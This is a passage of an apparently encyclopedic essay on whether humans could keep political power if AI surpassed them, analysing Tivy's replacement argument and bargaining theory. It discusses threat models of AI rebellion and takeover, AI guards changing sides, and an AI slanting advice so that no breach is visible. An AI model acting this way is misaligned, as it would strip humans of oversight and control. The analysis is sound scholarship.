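# Whether humans can retain political power if AI surpasses them in general capability

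## The argument that only superior capability makes power secure

Humans hold all political power. They write the laws, command the armies and own the land and the factories. Writers disagree about whether people could still decide how their societies run if artificial intelligence (AI) systems became better than humans at nearly everything that governing, fighting and producing require. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about what it means to hold power.

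Wolf Tivy, an editor of the political magazine Palladium, argued in August 2023 that people keep a political position only while they are much stronger than their rivals in the things that decide conflicts. "Power follows substance," Tivy (2023) wrote in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*. In his view, humans hold their current position because they out-think and out-organise everything else on the planet. Once machines do that better, he argued, no law, agreement or custom will protect humans' position, and the machines will replace them. In a talk the next spring, *Make Yourself Human Again*, Tivy (2024) attributed humanity's place in the world to its "monopoly on intelligent agency", which he said AI would end.

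Tivy's 2023 essay opens at a dinner party, where a guest argued that humans would always have the last word because a machine is only a tool. Tivy asked what would happen if he got into a fight with the tool, and the guest seemed to find the question absurd. Much of the dispute over Tivy's argument goes back to this exchange, because an AI system, unlike an ordinary tool, might have plans.

### The terms

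Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of cognitive work that humans do, including acting on its own plans. For example, an AGI could learn any job in an office and then decide, without anyone asking, that the firm should move somewhere cheaper.

Other definitions of AGI do not mention plans. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises this definition for ignoring physical tasks such as moving about. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They propose measuring ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new memories, with tests that psychologists use on people. A system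 could meet either definition while doing only what its users ask. Tivy's definition centres on agency, and his AGI would form its own view of the world, act with no human in the loop, reprogram itself, recognise adversaries and defend itself against them.

Tivy's argument depends on whether AI beats humans at the work that keeps humans in charge, and calling a system AGI does little to show that it does. In September 2026, after the AI company OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

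He calls that work organised general intelligence, meaning the ability to understand, plan and act across all kinds of problems by coordinating many agents and resources, as states and firms do. A hospital, for example, can deal with a heart attack, a flooded basement and a shortage of nurses in one night, though no single person there could manage all three. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, sets a lower bar. It explicitly measures human-level AI, defined by the abilities of one educated person, rather than economy-level AI, defined by the pooled knowledge of all educated people. An AI system could therefore match one educated person without being able to rival a ministry of defence.

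But AI systems can organise too. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose joint capacities exceed those of any one model. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans, and human organisations, in nearly all cognitive work. So a ministry's main competitor might be ten thousand fairly ordinary AI systems that work well together.

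Practical superiority means being better in actual use, once cost, speed, numbers and reliability are counted. A robot waiter that never drops a plate is not practically superior to a human waiter if it costs far more to employ. The qualification matters because, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out, "human-level" has no fixed comparison group or resource budget. Test scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. According to the AGI Society's report, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software around it, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The benchmark requires an AI system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions.

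A decisive capability is one that determines who prevails when interests conflict, such as armed force, production or organisation. In a long strike it is often savings, because the side that can go longest without income wins even if the other has better speakers or lawyers. A political settlement is a lasting arrangement of rights, offices and benefits that the parties accept or put up with. State pensions are a familiar example, in which workers pay, retired people receive, and both groups go along with the arrangement despite their complaints.

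A secure position is a political position its holder can keep even if stronger parties would gain by taking it away. A retired teacher has one on a small scale if she can keep her garden when a developer with more money, more lawyers and bigger machines wants to build on it. Every day, weak parties keep things that stronger ones want, which seems to count against Tivy's argument. But he could reply that a powerful state and its police protect the teacher, and that humanity as a whole would have no such protector.

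### Six premises

Tivy wrote an essay and not a proof, and his steps lie scattered over several paragraphs. In order, they run like this:

1. Secure positions rest on a strong material advantage in decisive capabilities. Tivy offers this as a general truth about politics and allows no exceptions.
2. A political settlement is only as strong as its beneficiaries' ability to put down a rebellion. Humans might impose terms under which AI systems serve them as an "electric slave class", but the terms would last only as long as humans could defeat the systems that rejected them.
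3. Using AI to guard against AI is like relying on mercenaries for basic security. At some point the guards notice that they are the ones with the decisive power.
4. Societies phase out classes that have lost their function and cannot enforce their position, and they do it fastest in war. War puts pressure on every state to cut whatever does not help it win and to promote whatever does. Tivy's example is the bureaucracies that ran mass mobilisation in the world wars. He holds that they became the new regimes afterwards, among the winners and the losers alike.
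5. The advantage on which humans thrive is organised general intelligence.
6. AI could become practically superior to humans in organised general intelligence.

From these Tivy concludes that AI would replace humans.

Tivy expects the last premise to come true through ordinary business. With AGI, robots could staff the mines and factories and make their own spare parts. People would help enthusiastically because it would be profitable. The mixed economy of humans and machines would then reward the design of better machines, until machines could do all the work and outsmart anyone. Tivy says the result depends only on the relative balance of capabilities, so evidence that AI is progressing slowly would push back the expected date without weakening the argument.

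### How far the premises reach

The argument depends mainly on three premises. If secure positions need an advantage in decisive capabilities (1), if the human advantage is organised general intelligence (5), and if AI overtakes humans in it (6), then the human position stops being secure. This inference requires a strong reading of premise 5, in which organised general intelligence is either the only decisive advantage humans have or the source of their other advantages. If people kept sole physical control of the power stations that run all the computers, for example, they could still be secure even if machines out-thought them on every subject.

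There is a decent case for the strong reading. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes general intelligence as a "meta-capability", one that helps its owner acquire others. Humans have no fur and swim poorly, but general intelligence gave them clothing, farming and navigation. An opponent that planned better than humans would presumably plan how to get past the guards at the power station. Still, being able to acquire a capability is different from having it, and acquiring it might take a long time if the guards knew what to look for.

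A position can be insecure for years without anyone losing it, so Tivy also has to explain how humans would be replaced. His essay describes two ways. One is rebellion, in which AI systems with aims of their own find humans in the way and defeat them. The other is displacement, the process in premise 4, which is driven by competition among humans. Generals and chief executives who replace slow people with fast machines beat those who do not, and after enough rounds of this very few people have a function left. Rebellion can happen only if AI systems act as adversaries, but displacement can happen even if they are perfectly obedient, so the claim that AI will never have goals of its own answers only the rebellion half of the argument.

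Premise 2 adds little to premise 1, because a claim about all political positions already covers those that come from settlements. It is included to counter the hope that a good enough constitution would make power secure. It also relates to a wider theory about why bargains break down when one side expects to become much stronger.

Much of the argument depends on premise 3, which treats AI as a mercenary. Humans have always relied on animals and equipment in war, from horses to satellites, and nobody thinks that these held the power. If AI is equipment in the same sense, its capability counts as its owners' capability. Humans with AI would then always be at least as strong as AI alone, so AI could never overtake them in the sense that premise 6 requires. Tivy rejects this way of counting because a mercenary, unlike a rifle, can change sides. Without premise 3, the rebellion half of the argument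 fails, but the displacement half survives, since the owners of obedient machines might have no use for other people.

Premise 1 has a different problem. If a decisive capability is whatever settles a conflict, it is nearly a truism that those who would win conflicts have the decisive capabilities. Only the word "material" gives the premise substance, and it seems to mean arms, factories and organisation, as opposed to legitimacy or habit. Yet Tivy's own general account of power gives legitimacy a large part. *Power Exists* (Tivy, 2024) describes society as many institutions that cooperate more or less well, with the formal state at the visible top and a story about legitimacy sustaining the whole arrangement. On this account, rulers can do almost nothing by decree. They have to keep winning cooperation, and political order needs constant renewal.

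On that account, having other people's loyalty is one of the decisive capabilities. This makes premise 1 easier to believe, because it no longer implies that beliefs do not matter. It also makes the premise less alarming, since humans might go on accepting other humans as rulers long after machines had become the better planners. But loyalty matters to a ruler who needs people to cooperate, and an economy of self-repairing robots would not require anyone's cooperation.

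In stating the conclusion, Tivy speaks of obsolescence, replacement, liquidation and extinction within a few paragraphs, but these are different claims. The premises come closest to supporting loss of power, which means that humans no longer decide how society runs. Loss of welfare means that people also live badly, which requires that whoever decides has some reason to leave them poor or to use up what they need. Extinction requires still more. Tivy expects it because automated factories can control their own indoor conditions, so pollution that kills people would not hurt production. This explains how extinction could happen without malice, but does not make it certain, because a system able to poison the air could also keep it clean, and whether it would use the resources needed to do so depends on its goals.

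In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), written at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, the philosopher Adam Bales gives an example that distinguishes power from welfare. Humans keep most of the Earth's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People might live very well on Earth but have no say in nearly everything that happens in the galaxy. Bales thinks this outcome is possible even if the AI systems are purely selfish, provided humans have weapons destructive enough to make the Earth not worth fighting for.

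Tivy seems nearly certain of what would follow once AI is practically superior, but less certain that it will become so. He calls the replacement of humans "inevitable" at that point and their extinction "probable". Near the end, though, he grants that the whole scenario depends on unpredictable advances and might be missing some crucial consideration.

### Two things that could keep humans in place

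In Tivy's story, machines do all the productive work, but people still carry legal responsibility, own things, levy taxes, draw benefits, and fill the jobs that custom reserves for humans. Something would have to sustain these arrangements, and Tivy sees two possibilities: either humans retain a real power advantage over the AI systems, or the AI systems have a built-in will to let humans benefit.

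Tivy intends the power advantage to fit badly with the rest of the argument. If AI has become practically superior in the capability on which human power rests, the advantage must come from something else. People could keep a separate decisive capability out of AI's reach, as in the power station example, or use some AI systems to control others, which raises the mercenary problem again. Tivy discusses only the second option, which leaves a gap, because much practical thinking about controlling AI concerns off-switches, restricted access and other advantages that do not depend on being cleverer than the AI.

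Researchers call this built-in will alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably pursues what is good for people. Tivy expects alignment to be easy for simple systems and perhaps impossible for superintelligent ones. His main reason is that engineers make things safe by building them, switching them off when they fail, cleaning up and building better ones. They would get no second try if the system that failed was smarter than they were and able to defend itself. He adds that the problem gets harder as systems improve, because a more intelligent agent finds more unforeseen ways to fulfil a goal.

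The point about second tries is serious, but how serious depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, which Tivy does not consider. Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI will lack concern for people, but lists several ways the assumption could be wrong. Developers might have enough rough control over a system's goals to secure a minimum of respect for humans. Training might limit the means AI systems will use. People might decline to deploy systems that do not show this minimal respect for humans.

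Tivy hardened his position in a December 2023 essay, *God Hates Singletons*, which Palladium summarises as claiming that nobody can align AI because agency is inherently unstable. A singleton is a single AI system that controls the world and stops anyone from building a dangerous rival. In the 2024 talk, he called it the only real plan that advocates of AI safety have, and thought it both tyrannical and impossible. He cited Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. The theorems are weak support for his view, because a limit on what a system can prove about itself does not imply that a machine will drift away from its aims. Aviation authorities, for example, approve flight software without requiring a proof by the software about itself.

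Tivy made a better point elsewhere in the talk, observing that humans are proof that general intelligence can exist, but that there is no comparable proof that a stable and aligned one can. This is correct, but it leaves the matter open, because nobody has seen a mind far beyond the human level either stay loyal to people or turn on them.

If alignment did work, humans would keep their benefits because stronger parties wanted them to, and could not keep them if those parties changed their minds. Their position would be insecure by Tivy's definition. Premise 1 would then be true and his conclusion false, so the premise alone does not establish the conclusion.

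His advice also changed. The 2023 essay ends with a choice between replacing humanity and stopping AGI. By the spring of 2024 he thought that slowing AI down would bring temporary relief at best, and he urged his listeners to stop worrying about AI and build up their own agency. It is hard to see how this helps if premise 6 is right, since a more determined human would still be weaker than the AI.

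### What keeping political power would mean

Testing these claims requires some idea of what humans would have to keep. Bales distinguishes two notions of power that people conflate in everyday talk. Power over others is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Power to achieve ends is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, and Bales is mainly interested in the capacity to build a good life.

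Power over others comes at someone else's expense, but power to achieve one's ends need not. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich and gain power to do many things, and the patients gain too. Bales uses this distinction to reject the argument that humans will lose power because AI will gain it and one party's gain in power is another's loss. The first premise is about power to achieve ends and the second is about power over others, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The same caution applies to Tivy's argument. Practical superiority is power to achieve ends, and it harms humans only where they and the machines want incompatible things. Tivy calls the human position a "niche", a term from ecology that implies rivalry.

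AI systems might not want power over people. Bales notes that they would have two reasons to seek it: to use human labour and to stop humans from interfering. Weak systems could not get such power, and very strong ones might not need human labour or be threatened by human opposition. He calls the range in between the Goldilocks zone and is not sure it exists. Systems beyond it could still ruin people's lives without giving them orders, by taking the land, energy and materials people live on. Bales thinks this is likely only if the systems have goals so large and long-lasting that more resources always help, and in 2024 he judged the arguments for expecting such goals to be speculative.

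He distinguishes three ways humans could lose out, all separate from extinction. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a good life. Disenfranchisement is humanity as a species losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This last one is closest to what people usually mean by losing political power.

Power can also be formal or actual. Formal power is authority that comes from law or office, while actual power is the ability to get an outcome when others resist. Combining this distinction with Bales's terms gives a rough test: humans keep political power if they can get their way on the decisions that shape society when AI systems, left to themselves, would decide otherwise. Some familiar cases show how the test applies, and one of them shows that it is incomplete.

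A constitutional monarch has extensive formal power. In Britain no act of parliament becomes law without royal assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and if one did, parliament would prevail. The monarch lives well but has almost no actual power over the country. Humans who signed whatever their AI systems drafted would be in the same situation, and their signatures would not show that they held actual power. However, monarchs have kept their palaces and other benefits for generations after losing both their function and their armies. This is a problem for premise 4, even if they kept those benefits with the permission of fellow humans.

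A single voter has almost no power over the result of an election, but voters together can remove a government that wants to stay. That is actual power, so the test has to apply to people acting together. Their power depends on other people's obedience. A defeated minister leaves because civil servants stop taking her calls and soldiers will not come to her aid. If AI systems did the work of the civil servants and soldiers, voters' power would depend on whether those systems obeyed the election result, even if voting itself stayed the same.

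The shareholder with a hired manager is the most encouraging case for humans. The manager knows the business better, makes nearly all the decisions, and may be cleverer in every respect, but the shareholder keeps actual power as long as she can dismiss him and the dismissal takes effect. So being less capable than one's agent is not in itself a loss of power. However, the dismissal takes effect only with the help of courts, banks that stop honouring his signature, and other managers who want the job, and without them she has only a share certificate. She can also lose her power less visibly, if the manager writes every report she reads and she can no longer tell when she ought to dismiss him. Tivy lists ownership among the roles left to humans, and these conditions determine whether that ownership is real or only nominal.

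A well-treated ward, such as an orphan with a kind and wealthy guardian, has a good life and excellent prospects but no means of insisting on them. Following the philosopher Philip Pettit, Bales allows that domination can consist in the mere ability to control someone, even if nobody uses it. But power over people is not always domination. Bales gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. Much depends on whether the stronger party can be held to account for how it treats the weaker one's interests. Most guardians answer to a court, and the coach's players can quit. Humans in the care of benevolent AI systems with nobody above them could neither appeal to a higher authority nor leave, so they would have lost political power even if they were happier than any people in history.

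The last case is a world in which ten people use obedient AI to rule everyone else. Humanity is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because his definition counts even the whims of a single human dictator as human influence over civilisation. He treats a takeover by a few people with AI as a separate danger and sets it aside. The rough test gives the same result, since humans do get their way against the machines. Yet almost everyone has lost all political power, and they would find little comfort in the fact that their rulers are human.

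Such a world, however likely it is, matters to the replies to Tivy. If the mercenary premise is true, the ten are in danger from their own guards, and their rule is a stage on the way to his conclusion. If the premise is false, AI systems can be loyal, and it matters whom they are loyal to. The test must therefore also require that people in general, not just some people, can get their way against both AI systems and the humans who command them.

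## Why political agreements hold or fail when power shifts

Tivy's first two premises are a theory of why agreements last. On this theory, people keep their rights and offices only while they could defeat anyone who tried to take them away. Political theorists have argued about claims like this since the seventeenth century. Most would accept part of Tivy's theory, but they disagree about whose force matters and what counts as force.

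### Force and opinion

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes considered an agreement in which two people trust each other to perform later. He argued that if no higher power can enforce the agreement, any reasonable suspicion makes it void, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other will follow. In the book's second part, *Of Common-Wealth*, he wrote that "Covenants, without the Sword, are but Words".

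Hobbes's argument resembles Tivy's, but Hobbes has a third party enforce agreements. A tenant can keep her lease against a much richer landlord because a court will send bailiffs to enforce it. So Tivy's second premise, that a settlement is only as strong as its beneficiaries' ability to put down a rebellion, applies only where no higher power can enforce the settlement on all parties. States are in that position with each other, and humanity would be in it with AI systems that no government could overpower.

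Hobbes expected people to set up a common power because none of them is safe without one, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. A century later, David Hume argued similarly in *Of the Original Contract* that people are so nearly equal in physical strength, and even in mental powers, that only their own consent could first have brought them under any authority. An AI system that ran in forty data centres and never slept would not be vulnerable in the way Hobbes describes, so it would have less reason than any human to submit to a common power.

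Hobbes also answered an imaginary opponent, the Fool, who asks why people should keep an agreement when they would gain by breaking it. Hobbes thought that once the other side has done its part, it is reasonable to do one's own, because nobody survives alone. Someone who openly breaks agreements can stay in an alliance only if the other members make a mistake, and it is foolish to stake one's life on that. The Fool is harder to answer when the prize is so large that the winner can ignore everyone else's power. Hobbes replied that nobody could reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that success would teach others to try the same thing. The first reply would not apply to an AI system that could reliably forecast its own victory. The second might still give it a reason to keep the agreement, if there were other AI systems that could follow its example.

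Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was true even of tyrants. A Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like cattle, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". The opinions Hume meant were that the government is useful, that these rulers have a right to power, and that owners have a right to their property. He treated fear as secondary because a tyrant can harm few people by his own strength, so anyone who fears him really fears the people who would obey him.

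If Hume is right, premise 1 is false of nearly every government in history, at least if a material advantage means arms and factories, because no cabinet could beat its own army. But his argument depends on weapons needing many people to use them. A ruler whose soldiers are machines built to obey has no guards to persuade, so force is no longer on the side of the governed.

If humans are the rulers and AI systems are the governed, Hume's maxim implies that the AI systems hold the force, and that human rule lasts as long as they believe humans have a right to it. Developers can try to train AI systems to believe this, and they have far more control over that training than any emperor had over his guards' upbringing.

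One of Hume's observations counts more directly against Tivy. Hume wrote that a government may last for "several ages" even when one group holds power and another holds the property. He thought this happened mostly where the original constitution gave the rich class no share in power, because its members then have no pretext for claiming authority and the public is attached to the old arrangement. A class with even a small share will gradually expand it, as the House of Commons did. If this carries over to AI, systems that produce most of a country's wealth could stay out of office for a long time, provided nobody gave them even a minor office to start with. But the public's attachment protected the old arrangement because rulers needed the public, and they may not need it if AI surpasses humans in general capability.

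### Holding power

In *Political Settlements and the Analysis of Institutions*, the economist Mushtaq Khan (2018) argues that organisations support, resist or distort rules according to their interests and capabilities, so the distribution of power among them can determine which institutions persist. He calls the relevant capability "holding power", roughly how long a group can hold out in a conflict with other groups or the state. According to Lavers's working paper on the role of ideas in politics, Khan defines a political settlement as a compatibility between groups' holding power and the resources institutions give them.

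Arms are only one source of holding power. Khan also counts money to live on during a struggle, the ability to organise and mobilise supporters, their willingness to bear losses, and a cause that other people find legitimate. An unarmed farmers' union may keep its subsidy for decades because its members can block the roads into the capital for longer than a government can tolerate. If an institution gives a group much less than it could win by holding out, the group has a reason to obstruct the institution until it changes or stops working.

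Khan's claim is milder than premise 1 because a group can keep something without being stronger than all the others. Each group keeps roughly what the others would find too much trouble to take. On Khan's account, humans would lose a great deal if they were weaker than their machines, but they would lose everything only if their holding power fell to zero.

Khan also doubts that signed agreements matter much. *Power, Pacts and Political Settlements* (Khan, 2018) replies to Tim Kelsall, who defines a political settlement as an agreement among powerful groups that ends a conflict. Khan objects that this doesn't explain why anyone would keep the agreement without an outside enforcer. He thinks a settlement emerges from the interactions of possibly thousands of organisations, and that a constitution only declares what its drafters intend. Many constitutions written after wars fail to achieve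 those aims. Settlements can also change without a new agreement, as when the decline of the coal industry weakens miners and their union.

On this view, people could learn little about their security from a charter of human rights that AI systems had formally accepted. They would need to know how long they could hold out if the systems stopped honouring it. Savings would help only while banks paid out, and people could not rely on being better organised, since the systems are assumed to surpass them at that too. People could still draw on their willingness to bear losses, and on their legitimacy if the systems or their owners cared about it.

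However, Behuria, Buur and Gray note in *Studying political settlements in Africa* that scholars have used "holding power" in varied ways, and using it loosely makes the theory circular. Whenever a weak-looking group keeps its benefits, a defender of the theory can credit it with hidden holding power, for example by saying that monarchs keep their palaces because they are popular. No evidence could then count against the theory.

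### A bargain that both sides want and cannot have

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War is destructive, so for any war there is some division of the spoils that would have left both sides better off without fighting. Sometimes the two sides fail to agree on it because each has secrets about its own strength and a reason to bluff. Even when neither has secrets, they can fail because of a commitment problem. If one side will later be able to break the bargain and gain by doing so, the other has no reason to accept it now.

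In Fearon's account, the declining side then attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary, but Fearon thinks such a promise was not even worth proposing, because everyone could see that a stronger Russia would break it.

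Suppose humans and an AI side (AI systems acting together) have something worth 1 to divide today and another thing worth 1 to divide tomorrow. A fight costs each side 0.1 and gives the winner everything from then on. Humans would win with probability 0.9 today but only 0.1 tomorrow.

If humans fight today, they can expect 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 today. Tomorrow they could expect 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0 from a fight, so the AI side can offer them nothing and they can do no better by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to them, less than the 1.7 they expect from fighting today, so they fight.

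Yet both sides could do better than fighting. If the AI side promised humans slightly more than 1.7 over the two days, humans would get more than they expect from a fight today, and the AI side would keep almost 0.3, which is more than the 0.1 it expects from a fight. But the AI side would have to hand over about 0.7 tomorrow, and humans know today that it could keep everything instead. A court that could enforce the promise would prevent the war.

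Now suppose humans' odds of winning fall only from 0.6 to 0.4. Fighting today is worth 1.1 to them. Tomorrow they could still expect 0.3 from a fight, so the AI side would have to leave them at least that much, and peace can be worth up to 1.3 to them. If the AI side concedes 0.8 today and 0.3 tomorrow, humans get as much as they would expect from war, while the AI side keeps 0.9 instead of the 0.7 it could expect from fighting. If it concedes slightly more, both sides do better than they would expect to by fighting.

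| | Odds fall from 0.9 to 0.1 | Odds fall from 0.6 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, fighting today | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| AI side, fighting today | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Humans, fighting tomorrow | 0 | 0.3 |
| Most that peace can give humans | 1 | 1.3 |
| Result | War | Peace |

If the two sides' odds of winning swap overnight, as they do in both cases, humans do better by fighting today when their current chance of winning is above two-thirds.

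Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Let M₁ be what the rising side can secure for itself by fighting, M₂ what the declining side can secure, B the total value of everything there is to divide, and δ a discount on the future. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(tomorrow) − M₁(today) > B − [M₁(today) + M₂(today)].

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus that the parties save by not fighting. In the first example, with no discounting, the AI side's value from fighting rises from 0.1 to 0.8, a shift of 0.7, while the surplus is only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2. Powell shows that the same condition explains wars over strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, and wars in which each side gains by striking first. In all these cases, the danger comes from large, rapid shifts in power.

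In this model, the side losing power is the one with a reason to attack, whereas in Tivy's story the machines rebel. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to reason this way about each other's AI projects. They describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, using anything from cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise.

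Humans might not attack even when their odds of winning were about to collapse, because fighting could do them too much harm. In the first example, war is no longer worthwhile for them if the harm from fighting is 0.8 instead of 0.1. A society that ran its hospitals and food supply on AI might well suffer that much harm. It would then keep the peace and get nothing tomorrow, so the absence of war would not show that its position was secure.

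A slow shift in power can have the same result. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weakening state keeps conceding and never fights, because at each step it is just as well off conceding as fighting. War occurs only when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, would cause a sudden jump in the other state's strength. Powell finds that this jump has to be fairly large under more natural assumptions about the cost of war. Similarly, people who handed payroll to AI, then procurement, then police dispatch might never reach a step worth fighting over.

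These models support Premise 2 as a claim about promises. Without an enforcer, the weaker side can count on the stronger side only for what it would have reason to give anyway. The weaker side need not end up with nothing, though, because it can make attacking it more damaging to the attacker. Suppose the damage to the AI side from a fight tomorrow were 0.5 instead of 0.1. The AI side would then expect only 0.4 from fighting and would prefer any settlement that left humans less than 0.6. How much of that 0.6 humans got would depend on who could make the final offer.

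### When many would punish a breach

Within countries, though, some rulers obey rules that nobody above them enforces. The political scientist Barry Weingast offered an explanation in a 1997 article. In his model, a ruler faces two groups of citizens, who can overthrow the ruler only if both resist. Resisting harms the group that does it, and a group that resists alone also fails. The ruler can therefore rob one group and share the proceeds with the other, which then has no wish to help the first. But if each group expects the other to resist any breach of the rules, even one that harms only one group, the ruler obeys them out of self-interest.

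Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends largely on whether the groups agree about what counts as a breach. Weingast thought constitutions help by setting limits that everyone can see. His main example is England, where the Stuart kings acted against the Whigs while the Tories went along with it. When James II turned on the Tories as well, the two parties combined against him in the revolution of 1688, and afterwards they listed the royal acts they would not tolerate. Khan uses the same revolution to argue that settlements do not rest on pacts. The two accounts are compatible, since people can use a document to judge when to resist even if their power to resist comes from elsewhere. Extending the vote may also help, because a ruling class finds a vote harder to take back than a handout.

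Weingast's explanation is the most hopeful of these theories for weak parties, because they only have to be strong enough together to deter the ruler. If AI systems could defeat all humans combined, even perfect human solidarity would not deter them. Solidarity could matter a great deal before that point, or against a small group of people who own the AI. The obvious way to break it is to offer one country or class a share of the gains. The coalition that punishes rule-breaking might also include AI systems, if some of them had their own reasons to want the rules kept.

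For an agreement to hold, people also have to be able to notice when it is broken. Englishmen could tell when a king dismissed a judge. If an AI system slanted its advice slightly in one direction across a million decisions, there would be no visible breach, and the people harmed might never learn they had anything to resist.

### Motives, repeated dealings and enforcers

In Fearon's model, states are not especially greedy and understand each other's aims perfectly, but each wants more of what they are dividing. An AI system that valued human interests for their own sake would hand over the 0.7 share tomorrow without a court to enforce the agreement, so the commitment problem would disappear. Humans would still need to know that the system had these values before they gave up their chance to fight. Fearon also assumes that motives stay fixed, but retraining can change an AI system's aims,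 and so can anyone who gains control of it.

The example treats humans as a single player, which they are not. In another of Powell's models, a faction that controls a state goes to war even though this leaves the country as a whole with less, because winning gives the faction a larger share of what remains and a better chance of staying in office. A government or a company could likewise push ahead with AI that weakens humanity's position, if it would lose its own position by falling behind. The bargain between humans and AI might then fail before anyone tried to negotiate it.

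Many agreements survive because the parties expect to deal with each other again, and whoever cheats now will lose the benefits of later cooperation. Fearon shows the limits of this with an example of two gunslingers in the same town. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. However long they expect to share the town, neither can rely on the threat of retaliation, because a dead victim can't retaliate. A breach by much stronger AI systems could also leave people permanently unable to respond. It is also unclear who would bear the reputation for cheating, since a developer may replace a model within months, and the old model's reputation need not affect how its successor behaves.

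Hobbes's remedy for the commitment problem was an enforcer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments to each other, which they have never had a reliable way to do. They also warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top of the hierarchy. An AI system strong enough to enforce agreements between humans and all other AI systems would solve the commitment problem among them, but they would then have the same problem with the enforcer.

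### Showing restraint in advance

Fearon suggests a remedy that needs no enforcer. A rising state can give away or limit some of its new strength so that its rivals have less reason to attack. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did.

Patell and Guest (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask: if the United States seemed likely to get powerful AI well before anyone else, how could it convince its rivals that it would not use the advantage to threaten their survival? One main obstacle is that penalties that look severe today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made enormously rich and strong. The other is that the people in charge might change, or might change their minds once they could dominate everyone.

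These obstacles defeat most of the usual ways to show good faith. An expensive gesture proves little, because an aggressive state would pay the same to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable, and it has more to gain from the delay than a peaceful state does. A public promise puts the government's reputation at stake, but a country that no longer needed the international system might not care much about its reputation.

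Patell and Guest see more promise in measures that put something material at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough to deter an attack, and a powerful enough United States might be able to take them back by force as it attacked.

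More ambitiously, a state could try to make the feared act impossible. It could build AI systems that lack the dangerous capabilities or refuse to use them no matter who gives the order, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Patell and Guest acknowledge that developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and that rivals would have to verify both what the known systems would do and that no secret ones existed. The guarantee would also have to survive as each generation of AI helped design the next, and if nobody could remove it, nobody could correct mistakes in it.

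They conclude that the United States will find it hard to prove its restraint if everyone is certain that it will gain overwhelming power. Proving restraint is easier if rivals doubt this, because the United States then only has to reduce their fear enough that a preventive war no longer looks worthwhile. The reassurance might not have to last forever, because rivals may hope to catch up.

Humans dealing with superintelligent AI could not count on catching up, so they would need a guarantee with no end date. But they build the AI, an advantage Austria-Hungary never had over Russia, and while it is still weak they can examine it, limit it and decide which machines it runs on. Data centres and power supplies that stay under human control would work much like the chips held abroad, restraining an AI system for as long as it needed them and could not seize them.

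Someone would have to keep guarding those sites, however, and Powell points out that the cost of permanent deterrence can undermine peace. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could probably deter the Soviet Union, but that paying to do so indefinitely might drive the country to war or into "some form of dictatorial government". People who had to watch their own machines forever would face a similar expense. They could save money by letting the machines do the watching, a temptation Eisenhower did not have.

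## What happens to ruling classes that lose their function

Fearon and Powell explain why a weakening party may lose what others have promised it, but not what happens to it afterwards. Tivy's fourth premise is that societies always phase out classes that have no function and cannot enforce their position, and that they do so fastest in war. Many such classes have existed, so this is probably the easiest of the six premises to test.

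"Phasing out" a ruling class could mean that it loses its office (the right to make or block public decisions), its wealth, its status (the rank and respect that other people give it), or its members' lives. Tivy calls humans in a world with advanced AGI an "expensive and doomed vestigial class, destined for liquidation", which suggests all four losses at once. Real ruling classes have usually suffered only some of them.

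### Burnham's managers and Orwell's reply

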